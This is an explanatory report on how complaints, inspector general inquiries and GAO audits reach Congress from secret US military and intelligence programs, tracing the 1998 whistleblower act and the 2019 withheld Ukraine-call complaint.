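# Whistleblower and auditor channels into secret US government programs

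## How secret programs are walled off, and who is allowed to look inside

The United States government hides some of its military and intelligence programs from most members of Congress and most officials with security clearances. When something goes wrong inside one of these programs, the press and the public usually cannot see it. News of the problem can still get out lawfully in three ways. Someone who works on the program can file a complaint. An inspector general, an official who audits and investigates an agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress, can open an inquiry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, can conduct an audit. These channels were developed for spying, weapons and satellite programs. They would also have to serve for a classified AI program, meaning government development or use of artificial intelligence whose existence,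 purpose or results are secret, including work by contractors.

### Levels, compartments and being read in

Classified information has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage a leak would do to national security. A clearance makes its holder eligible to see information up to one of those levels. To get access, the holder must also have a need-to-know, which means that whoever controls the information has judged that the holder's job requires it.

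For the most sensitive work, agencies add compartments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) describes these as control systems within a classification level, most often Top Secret, though people sometimes mistakenly call them levels above Top Secret. The intelligence community, the 18 US agencies and offices that the law counts as intelligence bodies, calls its versions controlled access programs. One covers human intelligence and can contain its own compartments and sub-compartments. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the intelligence community, must revalidate each program every year or let it end.

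The Pentagon's equivalent is the special access program (SAP), whose secrets are open only to people on an approved list, whatever clearance others hold. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows this protection when the threat to specific information is exceptional and the ordinary rules are inadequate, or when a statute requires it. SAPs are also nested, with broad "umbrellas" divided into compartments and sub-compartments.

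To be read in, or formally added to a program's access list, a candidate must have a valid need-to-know, the right clearance and a satisfactory personnel security record, and must be someone who will contribute to carrying out or overseeing the program. According to the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), a person who already has access submits the request, a designated official approves it, and the newcomer signs an indoctrination and non-disclosure agreement. The policy tells managers to keep the list to the minimum number of people necessary. Almost everyone who might see a problem firsthand therefore has access because an insider requested it. The main exception is a small group of officials whose positions give them access to all the Pentagon's special access programs, an arrangement the Deputy Secretary of Defense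 approves every year.

Programs also differ in how much the government admits. The government admits that an acknowledged program exists but keeps the details secret. It keeps even the existence of an unacknowledged program secret from anyone who hasn't been given access. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long followed government secrecy, cites Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, as a past example. The intelligence community also has unacknowledged programs. A waived special access program is an unacknowledged Pentagon program that the Secretary of Defense has also exempted from normal reporting to Congress, on the ground that reporting would harm national security.

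### What Congress hears without asking

The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* gives the DNI and the heads of intelligence agencies a broad duty to keep the Senate and House intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant planned activities and significant failures. They must also hand over material that either committee requests for its work. But the duty applies only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters", language an agency can cite to justify withholding information.

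The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires the DNI to brief Congress on every controlled access program at least twice a year. An agency head must notify Congress before creating a program or a new sub-compartment, and no intelligence money may go to it until Congress receives that notice. Each agency also sends a yearly list of its active and closed compartments. The briefings, notices and lists go to the intelligence committees, the two Appropriations committees and the four party leaders in Congress, but not to the Armed Services committees.

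The main law for the Pentagon is section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 1987. Reports under it go to the "defense committees", which are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in each chamber and the Appropriations subcommittees that handle defense money. The law required a report every March giving the total amount requested for special access programs and, for each program, a short description, its milestones, its cost so far and its projected cost for several years ahead. Another report, due every February, had to justify each new program and name existing programs with a similar technology or mission.

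Accounts of special access oversight usually mention those two reports first, but the legal duty to send them has lapsed. A 2016 provision, which appears in a note to the U.S. Code, ended the requirement for a long list of Pentagon reports, including these two, after December 31, 2021. Nothing in the code as amended through December 2024 restores it for them. The Pentagon may well go on reporting anyway, since the committees control its budget. Its 2024 instruction still has program officials help report on special access programs "in accordance with congressional reporting requirements", but that wording doesn't make clear whether the two reports continue.

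The same termination list does not include another, arguably more useful, part of section 119, under which no special access program may start until 30 days after the defense committees are notified. The Secretary must also normally notify them 14 days before changing a program's classification or making secrets from it public.

Congress needs staff who can study the reports it receives, but the Department of Defense limits their access. Members of the defense committees may see all non-waived programs within their committee's jurisdiction, but only one professional staff member per party on each committee may see that whole set. Members' personal aides get no access. A lawmaker from another committee can request access to a non-waived program, and the Pentagon then consults the chairs and ranking members of that chamber's defense committees. If one of them objects, the Secretary or Deputy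 Secretary of Defense decides.

### Waived programs and the Gang of Eight

Section 119 lets the Secretary of Defense leave information out of a report, case by case, when including it would harm national security. The Secretary must then give that information, with the reason for the waiver, to the chair and the ranking minority member (the senior member from the smaller party) of each defense committee. The Pentagon's instruction adds the committees' staff directors and one security manager per committee. The U.S. Air Force's *AFPD16-7* (2017) listed the same people except the security managers. Anyone else in Congress needs the approval of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to get access.

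The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of these lawmakers at eight, which fits the chairs and ranking members of the four full committees. The statute lists the two defense subcommittees separately, bringing the total to twelve posts, though one lawmaker can hold two of them.

This group of eight can be confused with the Gang of Eight, a separate group of congressional leaders. The Gang of Eight usually deals with covert action, which means secret operations meant to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. The U.S. Code lets the President, in extraordinary circumstances, report a covert action to these leaders instead of the full intelligence committees.

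| Chamber | Told of a waived Pentagon program | Gang of Eight |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | Chair and ranking member of Armed Services, of Appropriations, and of the Appropriations defense subcommittee | Majority leader, minority leader, chair and ranking member of the intelligence committee |
| House | Chair and ranking member of Armed Services, of Appropriations, and of the Appropriations defense subcommittee | Speaker, minority leader, chair and ranking member of the intelligence committee |

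No post appears in both columns, but in practice access overlaps somewhat. The heads of the intelligence committees can get access to a waived Pentagon program if it falls within their jurisdiction, and each of the four party leaders may nominate one aide for access to "all DoD SAPs", which is hard to reconcile with the short list for waived ones. Still, a Speaker of the House could know about a covert action and have no briefing on a waived weapons program, while the chair of House Armed Services could be in the opposite position.

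A few programs fall under other rules. The Pentagon restricts some programs through what it calls alternative compensatory control measures. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* applies much the same notice rule to them, but lets the Secretary start a program first and tell the committees within ten days if waiting would cause "exceptionally grave damage". For the agency that manages nuclear weapons, the U.S. Code goes further and allows the 30-day notice to be waived, with the details going to the chairs and ranking members. Since 2022, the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* has covered the remaining programs, including secret ones that other parts of government set up at the President's direction. These are reported to the four party leaders and not to any committee.

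### Why it matters which side a program is on

Nine of the 18 intelligence bodies on the Congressional Research Service's list, including the National Security Agency (NSA), belong to the Defense Department. Which congressional committee oversees a Pentagon program therefore depends on whether it is an intelligence program. For special access programs, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense decides that, and the department gives the intelligence committees access only to the ones these officials have designated as intelligence or intelligence-related. This gives the department a large say in which committee oversees its special access programs.

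Since 2021, Congress has barred the Secretary of Defense and the DNI from taking any action that cuts the defense committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction. Since December 2024, it has also required intelligence agencies to give notice before moving a capability from a controlled access program to a special access program, unless an urgent counterintelligence problem or a reorganization forces the move.

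The label also determines which complaint law applies. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) traces the rules for intelligence employees and contractors to the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA), which sets the procedure for taking an "urgent concern" about an intelligence activity to the intelligence committees. The older Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees elsewhere but excludes intelligence staff, and a separate statute covers members of the armed forces. If a civilian engineer at the NSA and another working on a secret Air Force drone found the same flaw in the same software, different laws would apply to their complaints, and different committees would have a claim to hear them.

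The Department of Defense forbids contractors to give special access material to members of Congress or congressional staff without approval from the director of its special access office. On the intelligence side, the U.S. Code requires secrecy agreements to state that they do not bar disclosures to Congress. These rules do not strictly contradict each other, since the first covers handing over program material and the second covers what a signed agreement may forbid. But a contractor's employee could reasonably find it hard to work out from them what is allowed.

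### Three ways in

A complaint always comes from someone who already knows the secret, and it lets them tell a person in authority without breaking the law. In the intelligence community, it normally goes first to an inspector general and then to Congress through the head of the agency.

An inspector general examines a program from within the agency, through an audit, inspection or investigation. An insider's complaint can prompt an inquiry, but so can the inspector general's own work plan or a request from Congress or the agency head, so nobody on the program has to speak up first. Most agencies have their own inspector general, and the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) handles matters that concern the DNI's office or the intelligence community as a whole.

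GAO audits show Congress how an agency is spending its money and whether a program works. They nearly always begin because a committee requests them or a law requires them. The Department of Defense admits GAO staff to special access programs project by project, and it first consults the leaders of the defense committees unless legislation has already assigned the work. An audit therefore depends on someone in Congress knowing enough about the program to ask for one.

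### Five steps

Whichever route a report takes, someone must notice the problem, report it, be believed, be allowed to pass it on, and reach a person who can act.

Secrecy makes each of these steps harder. Only people on the access list can notice a problem, and someone read in to a single sub-compartment may see a symptom without its cause. Reporting it puts a career at risk, since losing a clearance can mean losing the profession. The official who must decide whether to believe the report may have no outside expert to consult. Permission can depend on the head of the agency that the complaint is about. Even the ranking member of a defense committee, who has real influence over a waived program's budget, can discuss a fault in it with only a handful of people.

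If any of the five steps fails, Congress hears nothing, just as when a program has no problem to report, and outsiders can't tell the two cases apart. Evaluating a route therefore requires knowing how often serious problems get through all five steps, and at which step the others stop.

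## How an intelligence employee's complaint reaches Congress

The ICWPA, the 1998 whistleblower act, governs how an intelligence employee's complaint about a serious problem reaches the congressional intelligence committees. An inspector general first judges whether the complaint looks credible, and the agency head then has a week to forward it to the committees. Congress gave the agency head this role as part of a compromise with the White House, and most of the procedure's weaknesses come from that choice.

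### Filing the complaint

Congress set out nearly the same procedure in three statutes. One covers the CIA, another covers the Pentagon's intelligence agencies and the FBI, among others, and a third, from 2010, covers the ICIG. The ICIG procedure, in section 3033 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, is open to employees of any of the 18 intelligence bodies, people assigned to one, and employees of contractors, according to the April 2026 text reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*.

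Employees can often choose an inspector general closer to their own agency instead. CIA staff can go to the CIA's inspector general, and FBI staff to the Justice Department's. PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* reprints the general statute, which lets staff of the NSA and three other Pentagon agencies file with either the Defense Department's inspector general or their own agency's. An agency inspector general who receives a complaint has seven days to pass it to the Defense Department's.

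In December 2024 Congress made it somewhat easier to file a complaint. Former intelligence employees can now complain about things that happened while they were employed. Complaints must be in writing, but the inspector general has to help the employee write one or, if that isn't feasible, write down a spoken account.

Another 2024 change covers people who give an inspector general secrets they had no clearance or authority to see. If they follow the security rules for the disclosure, the law treats it as authorized, and it doesn't violate their secrecy agreements. They must still store and handle the material properly. This change could matter a good deal in a compartmented program, where an employee may come across evidence from another compartment.

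### Fourteen days, then seven

The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible", a much lower standard than proof. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998), the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's report on its bill, explains that the inspector general was to have only a limited power to judge the allegations as the employee made them.

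The inspector general's 14 days to decide used to start when the complaint arrived. Since December 2024, they have started when the employee confirms that they intend to report the matter to Congress. The inspector general then sends the decision and the complaint to the agency head (for the ICIG, the DNI). The DNI must forward them to the intelligence committees within seven calendar days and may add comments. The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days.

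Suppose an analyst in the DNI's office gives the ICIG a written complaint on Monday, March 1, 2027, and on Thursday, March 4, confirms that she intends to take it to Congress. The ICIG finds the complaint credible, and both the ICIG and the DNI take all the time the law allows.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The analyst files her complaint |
| March 4 | She confirms that she intends to report to Congress, and the 14 days begin |
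| March 17 | Last day for the ICIG to judge credibility; the complaint goes to the DNI |
| March 20 | Last day for the ICIG to tell the analyst |
| March 24 | Last day for the DNI to forward the complaint to the committees |
| March 27 | Last day for the ICIG to tell the analyst that the DNI has forwarded it |

The committees have the complaint 20 days after she confirms. Under the old rule they would have had it by March 21, three days earlier in this example. The delay would be longer if she didn't know that she had to confirm, because the law sets no deadline for anyone to ask her. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* gives the old rule, with the 14 days running from receipt, and invites employees to report by telephone. An employee who relied on it could wait without knowing that the 14 days hadn't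 started.

The law also lets the analyst, on her own, tell any member or staffer of the intelligence committees that she has filed a complaint and when, but not what it is about. A committee that knows the date can work out when to expect the complaint and ask where it is.

She can't expect help from a judge, because the statute bars judicial review of actions the inspector general or the agency head takes under the procedure. If the committees had received nothing by the end of March 24, her best hope would be the ICIG, who must notify them of any unresolved difference with the DNI that affects the ICIG's duties.

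The general statute has a safeguard for complaints that involve the agency head personally. An agency head who decides that a complaint poses a conflict of interest returns it to the inspector general, who sends it to the DNI instead and, for a Pentagon agency, also to the Secretary of Defense. The ICIG's statute has no such provision, and the substitute recipient under the general statute is the DNI, so a complaint about the DNI, like the one in 2025, depends on the DNI to forward it.

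### If the inspector general does not believe it

If the inspector general does not find an employee's complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may take it directly to one or both of the intelligence committees. She must first send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice that she intends to contact the committees. She must then get and follow the agency head's instructions on how to contact them without exposing secrets.

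A security direction is useful because the analyst may not know which committee staff have the right clearances, and a call on an ordinary phone could reveal the secret she is trying to protect. But the law sets no deadline for the direction. If the ICIG rejected her complaint on March 17 and she gave notice on March 22, the DNI could reply the next day or months later. If the DNI never replied, she could not lawfully use her right to contact the committees.

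The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's bill for fiscal 2027 would require inspectors general to give the employee security guidance within seven calendar days of the notice, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In the example, the deadline would be March 29. The committee describes this as the inspector general's duty, not the agency head's, so the official with the most reason to delay would no longer control the timing. The general statute, as it stood in September 2026, had no such deadline.

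A second gap is that the current text of the statute doesn't open the direct route when the inspector general handles a complaint properly but the agency head then doesn't forward it to Congress. The route does open if the inspector general disbelieves the complaint or doesn't pass it on accurately to the agency head. The House committee seems to have wanted a broader route. Its 1998 report says that an employee could go directly to the committees whenever a complaint was "not transmitted to Congress", and that the employee alone would judge whether the version sent was accurate.

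Read literally, the current wording would also send Congress complaints that the inspector general does not find credible. The inspector general must determine "whether" a complaint appears credible and send that determination, with the complaint, to the agency head, who must forward whatever arrives. The 1998 bill was clearer and allowed only credible complaints to go forward. DeVine still describes the duty that way, and the direct route to the committees would have little purpose if every complaint reached them anyway.

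### What counts as an urgent concern

The procedure covers only an "urgent concern", which can be one of three kinds. The broadest is a "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order ..." in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity. It must bear on national security and cannot be a mere "difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". The second kind is a false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding from Congress, on a material fact about an intelligence activity. The third is reprisal, or a threat of reprisal, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

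The policy exclusion keeps employees from using the procedure to appeal every decision they dislike. It rules out, for example, a complaint that an agency spends too much on satellites and too little on human spies. An employee who knows that the agency told Congress a satellite had passed tests it actually failed does have an urgent concern. Many cases are less clear. An engineer who says that a system is too unreliable to use may be reporting a serious deficiency, but her manager may call it a disagreement over how much risk to accept. The statute doesn't define "serious or flagrant" or say where a difference of opinion begins, so the outcome depends heavily on who applies the definition.

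Until 2022 the law didn't clearly settle who decides whether a complaint is an "urgent concern". In 2019 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch in practice, decided that a complaint the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) had found urgent did not meet the legal definition. Congress responded in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2022 by giving the inspector general who receives a complaint "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether it is an urgent concern.

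That amendment stops an agency head or the OLC from overruling an inspector general on the definition. It does not address claims of executive privilege, the President's asserted right to keep some information from Congress. It also leaves some doubt about whether employees can go directly to the committees when the inspector general finds their complaint credible but not urgent, since the provision for direct contact mentions only credibility and accuracy. DeVine reads the act as allowing them to do so.

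The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2023 widened the definition of an urgent concern, which no longer has to involve classified information. A complaint to the ICIG also no longer has to concern an activity "within the responsibility and authority" of the DNI, a phrase the OLC had relied on in 2019. It can now concern any intelligence activity of the federal government, provided the problem is a matter of national security.

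An employee who looked up the general statute could easily miss the wider definition, because the printed text still requires "classified information" and leaves out the inspector general's sole authority. Congress passed the wider definition on December 23, 2022. Four days later, it repealed and reenacted the whole section to tidy the U.S. Code, using wording from October 2021. Both amendments appear in the notes beneath the section, with a reference to a transitional provision on how they apply. DeVine treats the wider definition as current in all three statutes, but an NSA engineer without a lawyer might read the old one and conclude that her complaint doesn't qualify.

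Congress does not appear to have changed the procedure since December 2024. The intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025 as one division of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), but the 2026 reprints of the general statute and the ICIG's statute list no amendments from it. The House intelligence committee has passed a fiscal 2027 bill that would give the ICIG new authorities, as Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July.

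### How the agency head came to be in the path

Before 1998, an intelligence employee who wanted to tell Congress about classified wrongdoing could ask a manager for permission or go to the intelligence committees without it, but few did either. The House committee describes an unwritten understanding with the agencies at the time, under which managers might discourage employees from going directly to the committee but, so far as the committee knew, did not punish those who did.

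The understanding began to break down in November 1996, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that Congress could not give lower-ranking officials a right to share national security information with one of its members without official authorization. The OLC based this on the President's roles as commander in chief, head of the executive branch and the nation's "sole organ" in foreign relations. A panel had requested the opinion while reviewing an allegation that a State Department official gave secrets to a member of the House intelligence committee. The panel was conducting the review for the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed both the CIA and the intelligence community.

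The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 1998 would have required the President to tell all executive branch employees that they could lawfully disclose classified evidence of wrongdoing to the appropriate oversight committee or to their own representatives in Congress. The Clinton administration called this unconstitutional and threatened a veto, and House and Senate negotiators replaced the provision with a general statement of principle. In March 1998 the Senate passed a modified version as a separate bill by 93 votes to 1, and the administration threatened to veto that too.

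Porter Goss, who chaired the House intelligence committee, asked junior and mid-level intelligence officers what would encourage them to report serious problems. They wanted a protected path through the inspectors general in their own agencies. Committee staff also consulted the agencies' psychologists, who backed up these answers. Many officers didn't want to "break ranks" by going outside their agencies. Goss's bill, introduced in May 1998, therefore sent complaints from the inspector general to the agency head and then to Congress.

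The bill at first included a "holdback" clause, which recognized that an agency head could block a disclosure to Congress in exceptional circumstances. Administration witnesses called such a clause essential, while others called it a surrender of Congress's powers. Goss removed it. He also made the procedure an additional route rather than the only one, after witnesses on both sides warned against closing the others. His committee's version gave inspectors general 60 days to judge a complaint; they now have 14.

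### Who controls what an employee may tell Congress

Randolph Moss, a deputy assistant attorney general, put the executive's constitutional case to the House committee. Article II vests the executive power in the President and makes him commander in chief. Moss argued that anyone who decides to disclose classified information must therefore act on the President's authority and answer to him. In his view, Congress can't let a subordinate bypass executive review, even to speak to a member of Congress. Moss accepted Goss's bill as introduced, with the holdback clause, but not the Senate's bill.

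Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Congressional Research Service, thought both bills were constitutional. He argued from the debates at the 1787 convention that the commander in chief clause gave the President independent power only to "repel sudden attacks" and was also meant to keep the military under civilian control. Congress has regulated military affairs by ordinary legislation ever since. As head of the executive branch, the President must see that the laws are faithfully executed, including laws that keep him out of some of the branch's operations. Congress needs information to legislate, and Fisher found nothing to suggest that the framers meant to let the President deny it evidence of wrongdoing in the agencies.

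The disagreement is over whether the President alone controls classified information or Congress can regulate it by law. The House committee sided with Fisher, and its bill included a finding that "no basis in law exists" for requiring prior authorization of such disclosures to the intelligence committees. The committee pointed out that the CIA's own secrecy agreement let employees report unlawful or improper activities directly to those committees if they handled the material securely.

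The administration also had practical arguments, which the committee found compelling. An employee might reveal a covert action that the President had reported only to the Gang of Eight. A suspected spy might complain to Congress about the investigation and damage the prosecution, or an honest colleague might mistake a legitimate espionage inquiry for an abuse. A leak about Henry Kissinger's secret talks with China could have ruined them. Someone who sees one compartment often can't tell what a disclosure would damage elsewhere. But most of these examples support delaying a disclosure, removing names or limiting who hears it. They don't show that an agency head should be able to keep a complaint from Congress permanently, especially one about the agency head's own conduct.

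The committee looked to the Inspector General Act of 1978 for a compromise. The House had wanted inspectors general to report serious problems directly to Congress, but the Justice Department raised the same constitutional objection, and the Senate settled the matter by sending the reports through agency heads. The Senate explained at the time that an agency head might, in rare cases, delete material that the law forbade disclosing, and it expected the agency head to tell Congress what was missing and why. It took no position on the extent of the President's privilege and left him free to assert it case by case.

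The 1998 committee said it based its bill on this understanding. The bill's history therefore leaves room for a President to object, even though the statute says without exception that the agency head "shall" forward a complaint. The law set a mandatory deadline for sending complaints to Congress but let the executive branch see every complaint first. Neither side gave up its constitutional claim, and the dispute returned in 2019, when the White House Counsel's Office told the acting Director of National Intelligence that executive privilege covered much of a complaint.

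The compromise also left open what would happen to employees who skipped the procedure and went straight to the committees. The House committee hoped the executive branch would tolerate them again, as it had before 1996. The 1998 act itself contained almost nothing to protect them from punishment.

### How often employees use it

In 1998 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, expected the new procedure to bring inspectors general only slightly more complaints. That forecast is harder to check than it should be because the ICIG's twice-yearly report does not have to include how many employees filed urgent concerns, how many the ICIG found credible or how many the DNI forwarded on time. The ICIG sends the report to the DNI, who passes it to the intelligence committees. By statute, it must cover the subject of every investigation and audit, the significant problems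 found and the state of earlier recommendations, and include a certification of whether the ICIG had full access to information.

A count from the ICIG alone would also miss complaints that employees took to the inspectors general at the CIA, the Pentagon or the Justice Department. Congress tried to fix this in December 2019 by ordering the ICIG to set up a system for monthly notices about whistleblower complaints across the intelligence community. Under the provision as amended in 2023, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, the ICIG must issue written policies that protect whistleblowers' privacy before the system can start.

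In a September 2019 letter that DeVine quotes, Michael Atkinson, then the ICIG, told the House intelligence committee that his office had "on occasion" decided that a complaint under the procedure did not meet the legal test for an urgent concern. In those cases, he wrote, the DNI still had the complaint sent to the intelligence committees. Atkinson was in a dispute with the acting DNI, Joseph Maguire, when he wrote this, but Maguire agreed in testimony later that month that withholding the 2019 complaint had departed from past practice. Neither man's account establishes how many non-urgent complaints were sent.

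## The 2019 complaint withheld from Congress

The best-known test of the 1998 procedure began on August 12, 2019, when an intelligence employee filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, then the ICIG, about a phone call between President Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The intelligence committees would normally have received it by September 2, but the House committee didn't get it until late on September 25, because executive branch lawyers had concluded that the law didn't require anyone to send it.

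The employee had not heard the call but had learned about it from White House officials. The Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) summarizes their account. On July 25, they said, Trump pressed Zelenskyy to investigate Joe Biden, a possible rival in the 2020 election, and Biden's son Hunter. Trump also wanted Ukrainian investigators to meet his personal lawyer, Rudolph Giuliani, and Attorney General William Barr. About a dozen officials had monitored the call from the White House Situation Room. The employee added that White House officials had moved the call record to a computer system reserved for highly secret intelligence programs, and that the call might be connected to Trump's order suspending security aid to Ukraine.

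### Six weeks inside the executive branch

Atkinson used all 14 days the law allowed. On August 26 he sent the complaint to Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI, with his finding that it appeared credible and was an urgent concern. He thought the alleged request might amount to illegally soliciting a foreign campaign contribution and might expose a senior official to counterintelligence risks. He reported "some indicia of an arguable political bias" on the employee's part but still found the allegations credible. He had not asked for the White House's record of the call. The Federalist's *IC Inspector General Didn't Review Ukraine Call Before Forwarding Whistleblower Complaint* (2019) criticized this omission after his letter became public.

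Maguire then had seven days to forward the complaint to Congress. His general counsel, Jason Klitenic, asked the OLC whether Maguire had to do so. The OLC answered on September 3, a day after the deadline, that he did not.

The committees officially learned of the complaint on September 9. That day the Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) wrote to Adam Schiff, the Democrat who chaired the House intelligence committee, and Devin Nunes, its senior Republican. Atkinson reported that he had found a complaint credible and urgent and that Maguire was not passing it on. He wrote that he believed Maguire was acting in good faith, though departing from past practice. Atkinson did not say what the complaint was about. The next day Schiff (2019) accused Maguire of withholding it "contrary to your express obligations under the law".

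On September 13, the DNI's office defended the decision in a letter from Klitenic to the leaders of both committees (ODNI, 2019). He wrote that the complaint fell outside the legal definition of an urgent concern and involved "confidential and potentially privileged communications" by people outside the intelligence community, which Maguire had no authority to hand over on his own. That evening the House committee subpoenaed Maguire. In its September 17 reply, the DNI's office reminded Schiff that it had already explained how Maguire had handled the matter (ODNI, 2019).

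The same day, Atkinson told the committee that he and Maguire had reached an impasse (Intelligence Community Inspector General, 2019). Atkinson had asked for permission to reveal at least the general subject of the complaint but had not received it. He saw no sign that Maguire would give the employee a security direction, the instructions needed to contact the committees lawfully. Maguire had personally promised to protect the employee from reprisal, but Atkinson pointed out that the promise was not legally enforceable.

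The subject came out on the evening of September 18, when the *Washington Post* reported that the complaint involved Trump's communications with a foreign leader and a "promise". VOA News' *US Lawmakers Hold Closed Hearing on Whistleblower Complaint Said to Involve Trump* (2019) attributes the report to two former officials. Atkinson appeared before the House committee behind closed doors the next day. When the House Intelligence Committee (2019) published his two letters that day, Schiff said the committee still didn't have the complaint and couldn't tell whether the press had described it correctly.

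On September 24 the employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, notified Maguire that his client intended to go to the committee directly and asked for direction on how to do so securely. Schiff (2019) acknowledged the notice in a letter to Bakaj that day. Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry the same afternoon. The White House released its record of the call on September 25, and the DNI's office delivered the declassified complaint that night. The committee published the complaint the next morning, shortly before Maguire testified, and The Black Vault's *Whistleblower Complaint Against President Donald Trump Regarding Abuse of Power* reproduces the accompanying statement.

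### The Justice Department's argument

The OLC's opinion, signed by its head, Steven Engel, depends on one phrase in the ICIG's statute. In 2019 the statute defined the relevant kind of urgent concern as serious wrongdoing or failure "relating to the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" that the DNI was responsible for and had authority over.

Engel first considered the term "intelligence activity". The statute didn't define it, so he looked at how Congress used it elsewhere in the same body of law, where it usually meant work that the intelligence agencies carry out. A long-standing executive order defined it the same way. Because the President is not a member of the intelligence community and a diplomatic call is not an operation to collect or analyze intelligence, Engel concluded that the alleged misconduct, however serious, was unrelated to an intelligence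 activity.

He found support in the ICIG's other powers, which cover the programs and people that the DNI supervises. He wrote that the ICIG's job is "to watch the watchers", while the intelligence agencies themselves investigate foreign threats. He allowed that outsiders' actions could sometimes meet the definition, for example if they conspired with an intelligence officer or defrauded an intelligence agency, but the complaint alleged neither.

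Finally, Engel concluded that the procedure did not apply to the complaint at all. The law required the ICIG to assess complaints about urgent concerns and the DNI to forward what the ICIG sent under that provision. Engel reasoned that neither duty arose if a complaint was not about an urgent concern. In his view, a credible allegation of crime outside the intelligence community should instead be referred to the Justice Department, which had already sent this one to its Criminal Division. That alternative had an obvious weakness in this case because the complaint mentioned the department's own head, and referral would not inform Congress.

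Engel noted the executive branch's long-standing constitutional objection to laws that let subordinates disclose secrets to Congress, but said he didn't need to rely on it. Klitenic also raised it, quoting the Obama administration's 2010 warning that the ICIG's statute would be unconstitutional if it gave employees "unilateral discretion to disclose classified information to Congress". President Clinton had made a similar reservation when he signed the 1998 act, so administrations of both parties had taken this position.

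### Was the complaint an urgent concern?

Atkinson answered the OLC in a separate letter on September 17. In its later reply, the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) quotes passages in which he argued that the allegations "fall squarely within the jurisdiction" of the DNI, because leading the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign election interference is one of the DNI's most significant duties.

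About 70 inspectors general backed him in a joint letter dated October 22, calling the opinion "wrong as a matter of law and policy", according to The Washington Times (2019). They wrote through their umbrella body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, whose chair, Michael Horowitz, was the Justice Department's own inspector general. Law & Crime's *IG Handling FISA Probe, Others Blast OLC* quotes the letter at length. The signatories thought it absurd that the DNI could have responsibilities relating to election interference but be barred from reviewing what caused it.

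Engel replied on October 25 that he had not said this. The DNI was free to look into election interference, he said, but the law covered only problems related to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, and the DNI's interest in the subject did not meet that requirement.

On this point the wording favors the OLC. "Funding, administration, or operation" describes how an activity is run, and Atkinson mostly showed that the DNI's agencies study the kind of thing Trump allegedly did. The best argument for Atkinson's reading relies on a 2018 executive order he had cited, which required the DNI to report on foreign interference within 45 days of each federal election. Preparing that report is an intelligence activity, "relating to" is a loose phrase, and a President who invited interference would arguably cause a serious problem for the people writing the report. But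 American agencies collect intelligence on every important foreign government, so this reading would turn almost any official misconduct involving a foreign country into an urgent concern.

The inspectors general's second argument fits the statute better. It concerns the alleged misuse of a secret computer system to hide the record of the call, which looks much more like a problem in the operation of an intelligence activity. Engel answered that Atkinson had not mentioned this allegation when he found the complaint urgent, that nobody had identified a rule against using the system that way, and that Maguire had testified that how the White House stored its transcripts was not his responsibility. The second answer is weak, because the definition covers a "serious or flagrant problem" or an "abuse" as well as a violation of law. The third is stronger, because the system belonged to the National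 Security Council's staff, who work for the President and are outside the intelligence community. The first probably settles the matter for 2019, because Atkinson had rested his finding on the call.

### Who had the right to decide

The inspectors general had a stronger argument about who decides whether a complaint is an urgent concern than about what the term means. Talking Points Memo's *Inspectors General Bash DOJ Handling Of Ukraine Whistleblower's Complaint* quotes their statement that the law lets no agency head "review or second-guess" an inspector general's good-faith determination. They warned that employees would stop coming forward if agency heads could do so.

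Engel based his reply on the statute's wording. The statute required the ICIG to determine whether a complaint "appears credible", but it didn't assign the ICIG or anyone else to determine whether the complaint was an urgent concern. He concluded that every official with duties under the law, including the DNI, had to check that its terms applied before acting.

The statute's 2019 text does leave that question open, as Engel said. But under his reading, the DNI's view prevailed in practice because the DNI held the complaint, even though neither official's view was supposed to control. The statute also gave the DNI a way to disagree without withholding the complaint, since it required the DNI to forward the ICIG's transmittal within seven days "together with any comments" the DNI considered appropriate. Maguire could have sent the complaint with a note explaining why he and the OLC thought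 it didn't qualify, and the committees could have judged for themselves. That provision suggests Congress expected the DNI to argue with the ICIG in front of the committees rather than stop the complaint.

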